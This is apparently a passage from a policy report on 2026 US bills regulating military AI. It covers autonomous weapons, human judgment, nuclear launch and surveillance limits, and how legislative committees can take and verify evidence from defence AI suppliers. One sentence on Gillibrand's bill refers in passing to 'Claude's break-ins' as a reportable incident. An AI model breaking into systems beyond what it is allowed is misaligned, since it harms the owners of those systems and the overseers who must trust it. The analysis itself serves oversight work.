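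Legislators can't yet apply the seven questions to the November proposals, because the proposals are not written as clauses. In October, Cimino said that Anthropic was still working out whether and how ideas from Amodei's first essay on pacing could become policy language. A clause would have to define how "much stronger" is measured and assign the measurement to someone other than the lab.

### Blueprints for weapons

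Most of what frontier developers have published about weapons is in contracts and usage policies. Anthropic's limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" and OpenAI's limit on directing autonomous weapons are worded differently, and each suits the company that wrote it. Neither would stop a model from ranking people as targets for an officer to approve.

Defence AI firms have also published programmes, but Anduril's *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022) and *The Defense Reformation* (2024), by Palantir's Shyam Sankar, are mainly about how the Pentagon buys. Both propose faster buying, more competition and less reliance on the old contractors. Helsing says that it sells only to democracies, which is a useful limit on who may have its weapons. But democracies also hit the wrong targets, and this rule does not limit what the weapons may do.

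A plan to speed up procurement can affect safety without mentioning it, because it may save time by cutting testing. A legislator who receives such a plan should ask which reviews it would shorten, and who would then find the faults those reviews now catch.

Legislators can also ask companies to write the missing clauses. A committee could ask a frontier developer, a defence AI firm and a traditional arms maker each to define the weapons that need human approval, state the error rate at which the armed forces must withdraw a weapon, and say which of its own products the rule would stop. If a company says the rule would stop none, its products may be safe, or it may have written the rule to spare them. The committee should find out which before using the text.

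## Turning a company's limits into statute: the bills in Congress in 2026

Several of the bills that members of Congress wrote in 2026 started from Anthropic's two limits. In March, Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* that Senator Adam Schiff was drafting rules on the uses that Anthropic had refused. In June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that Coons's office linked to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards (*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). The sponsors, nearly all Democrats, hoped to attach their text to the NDAA because Congress has to pass it every year.

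### What changes when a contract term becomes law

| | Limit in Anthropic's contract | Same limit in a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The Pentagon, when it uses Claude | The Pentagon, whichever model it uses |
| Who can waive it | Anthropic | Congress, and any official the law names |
| Who enforces it | Anthropic, which cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude | Mainly Congress, through hearings and the budget |
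| After a change of supplier | It no longer applies | It still applies |

The last row matters most. Anthropic's limits stopped restricting the Pentagon when it replaced Claude. A statute would also cover the other suppliers, and Hegseth's own policy would help, because contracts that permit "any lawful use" would exclude a use as soon as Congress made it unlawful. Those contracts would not add anything stronger if Congress wrote a weak limit.

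Statutes are also hard to enforce. The bills by Schiff, by Senator Mark Kelly, and by Coons and Reed set no penalty for officials who break the rules, and people harmed by an American strike abroad can seldom get a US court to hear their case. In practice, a congressional committee has to find out about the breach and then threaten the budget. The duties to keep records and report to Congress therefore matter as much as the bans.

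One advantage of a contract is that Anthropic could write its limit for a product it knew and drop the limit once the product improved. Congress has to find wording that fits thousands of different systems for years.

### Five Senate bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Four more bills followed between 2 and 8 June. Kelly worked on his bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

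| Sponsors | Human judgment | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No killing by autonomous weapons without appropriate judgment and supervision | No use of AI to launch them | No spying on people without a legal reason |
| Gillibrand | No offensive fully autonomous weapons; senior approval for targeting tools | No use of AI to target or launch them | No mass surveillance |
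| Kelly and Subramanyam | "Ultimate human responsibility", certified by the Pentagon's chief tester | No clause | No clause |
| Schiff | A named commander answers for each attack or type of attack | A person must stay in the chain of decisions | Court order to track someone's location, including with bought data |
| Coons and Reed | The Directive's standard, plus consistent monitoring | No AI decision to launch | Warrant, with an exception for lawful activities |

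The sponsors disagree most about what human judgment means. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), improves on the Directive by listing what a commander or operator must be able to do: understand the setting in which the weapon operates, supervise it, stop it, and keep its use within the law. However, the weapon must allow supervision and termination only "when appropriate given system design". A company that sells a munition without a radio link could argue that a stop button is not appropriate to its design. The bill should instead require companies to design weapons that can be supervised and stopped.

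The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" by dividing it into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to people when they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk. These levels measure danger and don't specify how much judgment an officer must exercise. The sponsors' summary, *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026), describes the levels as scaling human oversight, but the bill attaches no extra duty to a Level 2 weapon.

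Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, makes a "designated commander" accountable however much the AI contributed, which prevents officers from blaming the software. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That may be a general accountable for thousands of strikes, who cannot exercise real judgment over each one. The duty would work better if it fell on the officer who approves the attack, with the general accountable for whether that officer had enough time and staff.

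Software that only proposes names is the hardest case for these bills. The HALO Act covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, but it exempts a system whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets, so a system like Lavender would probably be exempt. The Coons-Reed bill requires a review of any "artificial intelligence capability" but exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a language model that ranks targets needs a review. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers this case most clearly. It lists target recommendation for lethal operations among its "high-consequence" uses, each of which needs written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior. Congress would normally get 15 days'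 notice before the first operational use of each category.

Kelly and Schiff would require records of target data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for a later review. Gillibrand would require logs for high-consequence uses. The Coons-Reed bill would require only "system data" after the first operational tests, which might not show why an officer approved a strike.

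A ban on letting AI decide to launch is the easiest nuclear limit to accept, but it covers the least. If warning software tells a president that missiles are ten minutes away, the president still makes the decision, so the Coons-Reed ban would not apply, although a false alarm could be as disastrous as an AI's decision to launch. The HALO Act forbids removing people from actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. Gillibrand's ban also covers the choice of nuclear targets, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

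The surveillance clauses show how a company's limit can weaken when legislators write it into a bill. Amodei had complained about data on Americans that the government buys lawfully. The Coons-Reed clause covers data from any source, but it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so the practice he complained about would probably stay lawful. Schiff's version comes much closer to Anthropic's limit, because it names data brokers and generally requires an individual court order before the Pentagon can use AI to track someone's location in the United States.

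Schiff's bill also has the widest whistleblower protection. It covers everyone who develops, assesses or uses AI for military or intelligence purposes, allows anonymous complaints, and refers to the existing law that protects contractors' employees. An engineer at a supplier could therefore report that a targeting model was not ready. Kelly's bill would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal, but the Coons-Reed bill has no such clause. None of the three bills would protect a company that the Pentagon cuts off for speaking up, as happened to Anthropic.

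Gillibrand's bill would also put duties on the companies. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models for the Pentagon would have to report thefts and data poisoning within 72 hours, and dangerous model behaviour within seven days. A company would then be legally required to tell the Pentagon about an incident like Claude's break-ins, instead of doing so voluntarily. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined the bill, and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

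### A second source for each target

On 17 July, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, proposed a different safeguard. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with "a non-AI source" for the first five years. The bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is looser and calls for a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". A report that a language model drafted and an analyst lightly edited might qualify.

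The second source has to be independent for the check to be worth much. Take the recogniser described earlier, with its 95 correct alarms and 495 mistaken ones. Suppose that officers check every alarm against a second source that is also right 95% of the time about targets and about everything else, and that its errors have nothing to do with the first system's. It will confirm about 90 of the targets and about 25 of the mistakes:

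90 ÷ (90 + 25) ≈ 78%

So 78% of the confirmed targets are right, compared with 16% of the original alarms. But if the second source draws on the same phone records as the first, it will repeat most of its mistakes, even if a human wrote it, and the share of correct targets will stay close to 16%. A better clause would require a source that used neither the system's output nor the data behind it.

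Two other phrases need revision. The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses, and because of the "or", the weakest of the three is enough. It also requires an operator to verify "any target", which nobody can do in advance for a munition that finds its own target after launch. A strict reading would keep such weapons out of offensive use for five years. A loose reading would only require the operator to verify that enemy tanks are somewhere in a valley. The sponsors should specify which reading they intend.

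The five-year limit would expire whether or not the technology had improved. Tying its expiry to test results would make more sense. The Pentagon would also have to report to Congress after a year on how far the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. That requirement is more useful, because it would give both sides of the argument about speed some evidence.

### The Senate committee's text

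The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft NDAA on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Its military AI framework largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and takes substantial parts from Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association. The Republican majority accepted the framework into the base text, the version the committee starts from. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Slotkin took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement on "some left and right limits".

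The table traces the main provisions to the Directive, to Anthropic's limits, or to neither.

| Provision | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive |
| Operators can supervise the system | Neither, since the Directive requires no one to watch; close to the oversight Amodei asked for |
| Operators can intervene or terminate | Partly the Directive, under which a weapon that can't finish as intended must stop or ask for new input |
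| Fail-safes allow manual control | Neither; Kelly's bill |
| The system keeps records of target data and logic | Neither; Kelly's bill |
| Senior officials review the weapon | Directive |
| Testers try it against adaptive adversaries | Directive |
| A repository collects incidents and near misses | Neither; Kelly's bill |
| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Neither; members of both parties proposed it in 2023 |
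| No lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Anthropic's subject, in the Directive's words |
| No tracking or profiling of people in the US | Anthropic's limit, with less detail than in rival bills |

The ban on lethal force without human judgment permits much more than Anthropic's limit, though the two sound alike. Anthropic's contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but the committee's text would let the Pentagon use any model in such a weapon if the weapon passed the Pentagon's reviews and met the Directive's vague standard. The Arms Control Association notes that the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of these weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

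The fail-safe provision in Kelly's bill is difficult to apply because it calls for manual control when a weapon is jammed, and jamming cuts the operator off. A jammed weapon can only follow a rule set beforehand. The HALO Act contains such a rule, which bars an unmanned system that loses its link from selecting and attacking a target that no authorised person had already selected. The "last mile" modules used in Ukraine could still finish an attack on a vehicle the operator had marked, but a munition searching for any tank would have to hold its fire. Armed forces will dislike this rule because jamming is a main reason they want autonomy, but engineers can at least build it into a weapon and testers can check that it works.

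The incident repository is the most valuable new provision. Kelly's version would collect cases where a system selected the wrong target, even if nobody fired. Such near misses are probably far more common than wrongful strikes, and investigators can examine them without reaching a bombed site. Kelly models the repository on aviation safety reporting, in which crews describe their own errors so that others can avoid them. This kind of reporting depends on operators trusting that a report won't end their careers. Congress would receive classified briefings twice a year, while the public would get much less information than it gets about robotaxis.

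Several details of the Coons-Reed bill would be harmful if they came along with the rest:

- The bill replaces the Directive's three approving officials with one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who only has to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. That under secretary is Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic.
- The under secretary may "temporarily" waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict. The drafters presumably meant to set a maximum and have written something closer to a minimum.
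- An approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". A retrained vision model may look like a similar variant on paper and behave quite differently.
- A weapon that nobody continuously monitors can escape the review and oversight rules if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and no defence committee objects within 30 days.

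The last of these is reasonable, because requiring a supervisor could lead to more deaths if a weapon really does perform better without one. But the bill's testing duties apply only to systems covered by its general policy. An exempted weapon would no longer be covered, so the duty to test would lapse for the weapons that operate without supervision. The committees' right to object may also be void, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive without passing a law.

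### The office that would do the testing

The committee's text gives the main testing job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

The office's work would grow at the same time. The Coons-Reed bill makes the director responsible for every covered system, including those the office does not currently oversee. Kelly would also have the director certify each unsupervised autonomous weapon before fielding, arrange an independent attempt to fool or jam it, and publish testing standards within 18 months. Testing a single weapon can take thousands of trials, which require funding for the range, the aircraft and the staff.

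If the office has too little money, weapons will either wait for testing, and the Pentagon will blame the law for the delay, or pass after a superficial test, and the law will give false assurance. A sponsor who cares about testing should therefore set a minimum budget for the office alongside its new duties, and then persuade the appropriations committees to fund it, since they decide how much it actually gets.

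The committee also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Its commander would be the main operational test authority for those systems, according to PolicyRisk's *S4784*. The command would be independent of the companies that make drones but would still be under pressure to field them quickly, so the director's office should make the final decision on whether a weapon has passed.

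### Objections from both sides

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credit Congress with taking steps but find that important gaps remain. One gap is evident in the bills themselves, where most provisions concern the machine and its operator and few concern civilians. Kelly's bill would set up an office to reduce civilian harm and coordinate investigations of it, but the Arms Control Association does not list that office among the provisions in the committee's text. Without such investigations, the incident repository would mostly contain mistakes that soldiers noticed themselves.

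Supporters can reply that the committee's text was a large improvement on a directive the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Giovanni Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the text's reviews of AI models and its incident repository as important steps. Both views are reasonable, because a statutory review makes it harder to field a bad weapon but does little to stop an army from using a good one in the wrong place.

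The opposite worry is that the bills will slow the United States but not its rivals. Hegseth wants AI in everything the military does, as soon as possible. This objection is partly wrong, because the Kelly, Schiff, and Coons-Reed bills and the House bill all allow for defences against incoming missiles, where people react too slowly. In extraordinary circumstances, Gillibrand would let the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment. Responsible Statecraft quotes González, a critic of military AI, who calls it "misleading" to suggest that the legislation will prohibit its use.

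The objection is stronger for software updates. The HALO Act requires two new senior reviews whenever a weapon's algorithms change materially. If engineers release a material update every two weeks to keep up with an enemy's decoys, a single weapon would need 52 reviews a year. Senior officials would either delay the updates or approve them without reading the reviews. The Coons-Reed bill avoids this by exempting similar variants from new reviews, which is too lax. Kelly's approach is the most workable because it requires retesting after a significant update. Testers could prepare a fixed set of trials in advance, including decoys the engineers have never seen, and run each update through it in a few days.

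### From the June draft to the December text

The full Senate never began amending the committee's bill. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. The House committee's draft had only told the Pentagon to update the Directive with many of the same issues in mind, and left the details to the department. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

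Negotiators released a combined text on 8 December 2026, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes as a product of the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. The combined text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on the deputy directors of the operational testing office and the availability of its annual reports, and another on a repository and regional hubs for testing. That repository belongs to the centre that manages test ranges, so its presence does not mean that the incident repository survived. The text also keeps a Senate section, under its old title, on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes.

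These sections are separate from the June framework, which may have been dropped from the bill since the summer's news coverage. Negotiators could easily have replaced it with the House language, an instruction to update the Directive. A staffer can check by searching the December text for "autonomous weapon system" and for section 4577 of title 10, where Coons and Reed wanted to put the framework. If it is there, the details to check next are who signs the reviews, how long a waiver lasts and whether unmonitored weapons are exempt. The testing office's money would be in the funding tables in Division D.

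If the framework is missing, the Directive will remain the main rule, and the Pentagon will be able to change it. Reports under an existing law, listed in AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, would still show the committees which weapons the Pentagon had approved, but the Pentagon would decide what has to be proved about a weapon.

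## Taking evidence from companies and verifying it independently

Committees will still need facts that only companies hold, such as how often a seeker fails in snow, whatever the final act contains. The difficulty is getting those facts without letting suppliers decide the purpose of the rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that a government can make every formal decision itself and still not decide independently. Policymakers also need what the essay calls "informed authority", which includes setting the terms on which companies take part. The essay is about international talks, but a national committee has the same problem. Six steps, taken in order, help a committee keep that authority.

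### Step 1: Fix the policy aim

A committee should write down its aim before it invites any company. For example, it might want to keep weapons that choose their own targets out of towns until independent testers have measured how many false alarms the weapons raise there. Companies can then testify about how long such tests would take and what they would cost. If the stated aim is only "responsible military AI", the first company to send a detailed draft will in effect decide the committee's aim.

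States should agree on the outcomes they want before companies join international talks. According to SIPRI's essay, some companies are already taking part, but states have not yet agreed. Congress did something similar in 2018, when it set up a commission to advance American leadership in AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Toh and Ayoub (2026) note in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, that Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021, with support from both parties. Many of them may have been good ideas, but a commission with that task was unlikely to recommend that the armed forces use less AI.

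SIPRI's February 2026 report, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that buyers first ask whether they need AI for a particular job, and then whether something without AI would do it as well. A supplier has little reason to raise either question.

Legislators who know little about the technology may choose an impossible aim. They can reduce that risk by taking their first briefings from people with no commercial interest in it, such as military testers and the legislature's own researchers. They can also revise the aim after hearing from the companies, as long as they record what they changed and why.

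### Step 2: Ask for facts, and keep the question of acceptable force

A company knows where its product has failed, how it tested the product, what changed between versions, and what it would cost to add a way of stopping the weapon in flight. But it has no special knowledge of how many mistaken strikes a country should accept or whether a machine may select a person as a target, which are questions for legislators.

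Some questions are only partly about engineering, such as how high an object must score before a recogniser counts it as a target. Suppose that at a low setting the recogniser finds 95 of 100 tanks but also flags 200 civilian vehicles, and at a high setting it finds 70 tanks and flags 10 civilian vehicles. The company can measure both results, but choosing between them means weighing 25 more missed tanks against 190 more endangered civilian vehicles, which is not an engineering question. A committee should therefore ask for the results at several settings, and the law should specify who chooses the setting.

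SIPRI's procurement report recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test protocols. This keeps the choice of requirements with the state and lets suppliers design for them from the start instead of paying to change a finished product.

Cost estimates need checking too. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, contractors must give the Pentagon certified cost and pricing data for some contracts. Toh and Ayoub explain that Congress has raised the threshold for this requirement from $100,000 to $10 million, while inflation alone would have raised it to about $1.1 million. Companies that don't usually do business with the military are now exempt. So if a newer firm testifies that a testing rule would add $50 million to a programme, the Pentagon may have no certified figures to check the claim against.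 The committee should ask for the staff hours and invoices behind the estimate.

### Step 3: Require disclosure

Every witness should fill in a form before testifying. The form should cover:

- military contracts and subcontracts, including those held through a consortium or a reseller
- current bids, and unsuccessful ones from the past two years
- investments the witness holds in other suppliers, and suppliers' investments in the witness
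- money paid to lobbyists, political funds, researchers and think tanks that work on the subject
- any bill text or amendments the witness has given to members or staff
- former officials on the payroll, and former employees now in government

A House rule already requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts related to the hearing. A company's bids for contracts and its help drafting legislation matter as much. For example, a committee that asked Anthropic how to define an autonomous weapon would want to know about the company's reported bid in the drone-swarm contest.

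Staff cannot find all this in public databases, which omit classified contracts and give little detail about the purpose of others. The Pentagon also buys much of its new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual oversight rules. The July 2025 contracts with the four frontier developers were agreements of this type. Toh and Ayoub report that spending on such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About half of them go to groups of companies that bid together, and the public record sometimes omits some of the partners or how they divide the money.

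Voluntary projects may have to tolerate some anonymity. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is working with the UN human rights office to develop guidelines for companies. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* lists Microsoft and Hitachi America among the contributors and says some others chose not to be listed. The project needs companies to volunteer, and contributing doesn't commit them to anything. Still, the guidelines are meant to clarify what responsible procurement involves, so a government that uses them should ask who the unlisted contributors are. A legislature has less excuse for accepting anonymity, because it can make disclosure a condition of being heard.

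Officials should fill in the form as well. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025 and oversees how it buys weapons. He said he would stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances and give up his remaining shares. In the same year, the Army Reserve commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies.

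These safeguards address the conflict of interest in which an official favours a former employer, but they do little about decisions that benefit that employer along with the rest of the industry. For example, shortening testing for all drones would help Anduril without singling it out. Banning suppliers' employees from taking government jobs would be a mistake, since the armed forces need people who know how software companies work. But when an official who used to work for a supplier testifies that testing takes too long, the committee should also hear from a career tester who has never worked for one.

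### Step 4: Balance the witnesses

Legislators would do better to start by taking evidence from one company in each part of the industry than from five companies of the same kind. Bruun and Goussac distinguish five types of supplier, and each is likely to hold different facts. SIPRI's essay draws on a new SIPRI report that maps the military AI industry, and SIPRI has also published a shorter backgrounder on the industry's products, actors and relationships.

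| Type of supplier | Example | What to ask it for |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional arms maker | Lockheed Martin | Trial records for earlier versions of the weapon |
| Defence start-up | Shield AI | What happens when the drones lose contact |
| "Neo-prime", a newer firm that wins large contracts itself | Anduril, Palantir | What operators see on the screen, and how often they reject its advice |
| Large technology company | Microsoft | Where the logs are, and who can read them |
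| Provider of general-purpose models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Known failures, and what changed in the latest version |

The relationships between companies matter as much as the types of company. Toh and Ayoub found that Shield AI relies on Palantir for key components, so a committee that invited both would not get two independent views. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which labels data for the Army. Before choosing witnesses, staff should map who made the particular product's model, sensor, screen and aircraft, who labelled the data, and who owns shares in whom. A real rival is a valuable witness because it knows where such products usually fail and benefits from pointing this out. It also benefits from exaggerating, so the company it criticises should be able to reply.

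Military testers have seen products fail in tests, but many of them serve under officials who want the product soon, so it helps to invite retired testers too. Humanitarian lawyers can say which facts a commander needs before an attack is lawful. Independent engineers can quickly find gaps in a test method, although some rely on industry money for their research. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for this reason, and also recommend giving civil society groups better access to policymaking.

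People from places where these weapons are used know things that other witnesses don't. An American programme called SKYNET searched phone records from Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because his work often took him to areas where militants were active, and the government put him on a watch list. A reporter from the region could have told the programme's designers that journalists there travel like this. These witnesses may face danger at home or be unable to get a visa, so committees should accept written and remote evidence, and keep names confidential where necessary.

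The order in which witnesses appear affects what a committee learns. If companies speak first and the critics follow a week later, the members may have left and newspapers will already have reported the companies' claims. It is better to get the companies' statements in writing, give them to the other witnesses in advance, and question everyone on the same day.

### Step 5: Verify

The easiest way to check suppliers is to send them a questionnaire, and the Pentagon has tried it. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit asked vendors to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated performance and prevented manipulation of their models. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit's own review a year later found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review also found that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools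 to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

SIPRI's procurement report concludes that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, either in-house or through evaluators they trust. The Pentagon has instead relied partly on a supplier. It hired Scale AI, which also sells it work on language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Some industry leaders want the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the American aviation regulator, which let Boeing do much of its own checking before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

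The comparison is a fair warning about certification, but nobody can keep companies out of testing altogether, because they know their products best. A company can run trials and suggest likely weak points, but it should not also choose all the test cases, score the results and hold the only copy of them.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a more promising arrangement. Its AI Model Arena, a pilot launched in November 2025, tests different suppliers' models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry built it with a British company, Advai, so someone should check that Advai doesn't also work for the suppliers it helps to test. The ministry needs to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers will train their models to pass.

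Legislatures have few people who can judge such results. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Toh and Ayoub argue that such cuts have made members rely on experts with a stake in the outcome. They propose a new science and technology hub for Congress. Meanwhile, a committee can ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, to examine one programme in depth, and can borrow an engineer from a national laboratory for six months. One person with a security clearance and experience of running tests could catch many of the mistakes in the example at the end of this section.

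### What a purchase contract can compel

A committee cannot fly a drone over a test range, but it can require the ministry to buy only on terms that produce evidence. Two stages of a purchase matter most in SIPRI's account. The first is when the armed forces write down what the product must do, because adding safeguards later is difficult. The second is the contract, which settles what the supplier must "deliver and prove" and who answers for which failures. Useful terms would include these:

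- Disclosure: the supplier describes its training data, lists known failures, and hands over the documents that lawyers need for the legal review.
- Test access: government testers, or outsiders they choose, can run their own cases on the product before delivery and after each update.
- Incident reports: the supplier reports failures and near misses within a fixed time, including those that other customers have found, and keeps the records.
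- Subcontractors: the same duties apply to whoever made the model inside the product.
- Remedies: the buyer can withhold payment or stop using the product if the supplier fails to comply.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI already called for standard contract language on independent testing, on monitoring performance, and on what happens if the armed forces cannot use a product in line with the department's ethical principles. Committees should ask how many current contracts contain such language. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract suggests that the department can impose a standard clause on all its suppliers.

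A ministry can also make a voluntary guideline binding on a supplier by copying it into a contract that the supplier signs. UNIDIR's guidelines, for example, will not bind anyone by themselves. In the UNIDIR article *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that states need a shared framework for companies because companies make the decisive design choices long before anyone deploys the product.

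The buyer has to get these rights before signing, because its bargaining power drops afterwards. Toh and Ayoub give the example of the F-35 fighter, whose maintenance the Pentagon left to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, early in the programme. The Pentagon has struggled to oversee repairs and control costs ever since. Oversight is even harder when the supplier continuously updates the software, so the contract should treat each significant update as a new delivery.

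Companies may say that such terms are too slow for a war. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products develop in weeks or months, while traditional military purchases take years. Ukraine's experience suggests a compromise. Its military units can buy directly from Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review, although few details of how it works are public. If the supplier hands over its evidence once, when the product enters the catalogue, each unit can still buy quickly.

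SIPRI bases its advice on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and does not show that armies with stricter contracts get safer weapons. It warns that close cooperation with suppliers can let industry shape what the armed forces ask for. A supplier that helped write a requirement should therefore have no part in judging whether its own product meets it.

### Classified data and trade secrets

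Military AI can be opaque in three ways at once. Even engineers may not know how a model reaches its answers, the armed forces classify how they use it, and the company treats its design as a trade secret. Toh and Ayoub call this a "triple black box", and each problem needs a different remedy.

A committee can handle classified facts the same way as model reports, with a full version for people with clearance and a public summary. The summary can nearly always include the number of trials, which organisation ran them, and whether the product met the requirement. If the ministry withholds any of these facts, it should have to explain what an enemy could do with each one.

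Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle than companies suggest. A tester usually doesn't need a model's weights or source code to measure how often it fails, and can instead feed it images and count the mistakes, under an agreement not to reveal the design. Vendors of police and intelligence software have used confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold information about how their products are used. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, but it gives them no right to withhold anything from Congress. If a company tells a committee that information is proprietary, the committee should offer a closed session and issue a subpoena if the company still refuses.

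A committee should also ask the buyer for its internal papers. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others had developed. The Army could not control what users saw or did in it. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately, but a committee that had questioned only the companies would probably not have heard about the deficiencies.

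### Suppliers that fear retaliation

A company that tells Congress about a fault may lose its customer. Since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, suppliers have good reason to fear this.

A committee can make speaking up safer by sending the same written questions to every supplier of a type of product, so that no company appears to have volunteered. A subpoena also helps, because a company can tell an angry customer that it had no choice. Engineers who don't want to be identified can go to an inspector general, who can check their claims without naming them.

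Congress could also bar agencies from penalizing a supplier for accurate testimony, and require them to give written reasons before they exclude one that has recently testified. This would help in blatant cases, though an agency that wants to punish a company can often cite another reason. The protection should not guarantee anyone a contract. Otherwise a supplier with a poor product could testify about some minor fault and then claim that every lost sale was retaliation.

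### Step 6: Publish what was taken from whom, and why

When a committee reports a bill, it should publish a register of the proposals it received from outside. An entry for an imaginary proposal might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Exempt software updates from retesting if they are "minor" |
| Who proposed it | A drone maker with two Army contracts |
| Evidence offered | Records of 40 updates, of which 3 changed the weapon's accuracy |
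| Who checked it | An engineer on loan from a national laboratory |
| Decision | Accepted in part: updates that retrain the recogniser still need a test |
| Reason | All 3 of those updates had retrained it |

The register shows that the committee used the company's knowledge without simply adopting its clause. It also lets others object before the vote. For instance, a rival might point out that its own minor updates have caused failures the drone maker never saw.

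Companies may speak less freely if everything they propose becomes public, so closed meetings can be useful. In September, SIPRI held a closed two-day dialogue between states and companies on lawful military AI (SIPRI 2026). A legislature can also hold closed meetings and still publish who attended and which proposals it adopted afterwards, so that the public can see where a clause came from without a transcript.

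### A recogniser that is "99% accurate"

If a company testifies that its software recognises tanks with 99% accuracy, the software could still be useless. In a test on 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, software that never reported a tank would be right about the other 9,900 objects, so it would be 99% accurate.

Software that does report tanks makes 100 mistakes in this test if it is 99% accurate, and each mistake is either a missed tank or a false alarm. If it misses *m* of the 100 tanks, it finds 100 − *m*. It must also raise 100 − *m* false alarms, because its mistakes total 100. Exactly half of its alarms are therefore false, whether it finds nearly all the tanks or hardly any. The members need separate counts of missed tanks and false alarms, because they can't work out from the 99% figure how many tanks the software would find.

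The table lists further questions to ask, the document that should contain each answer, and the answers that should lead the committee to stop relying on the figure.

| Question | Document to demand | Answer that ends reliance on the figure |
|---|---|---|
| How many targets did it find and miss, and how many false alarms did it raise? | The full counts | The company has only the percentage |
| What were the objects that were not targets? | A list of object types, with numbers | Few or none of the vehicles that civilians drive where the army will use it |
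| Do any test images come from the same flights as the training images? | The time and place of each recording | Yes, or nobody knows |
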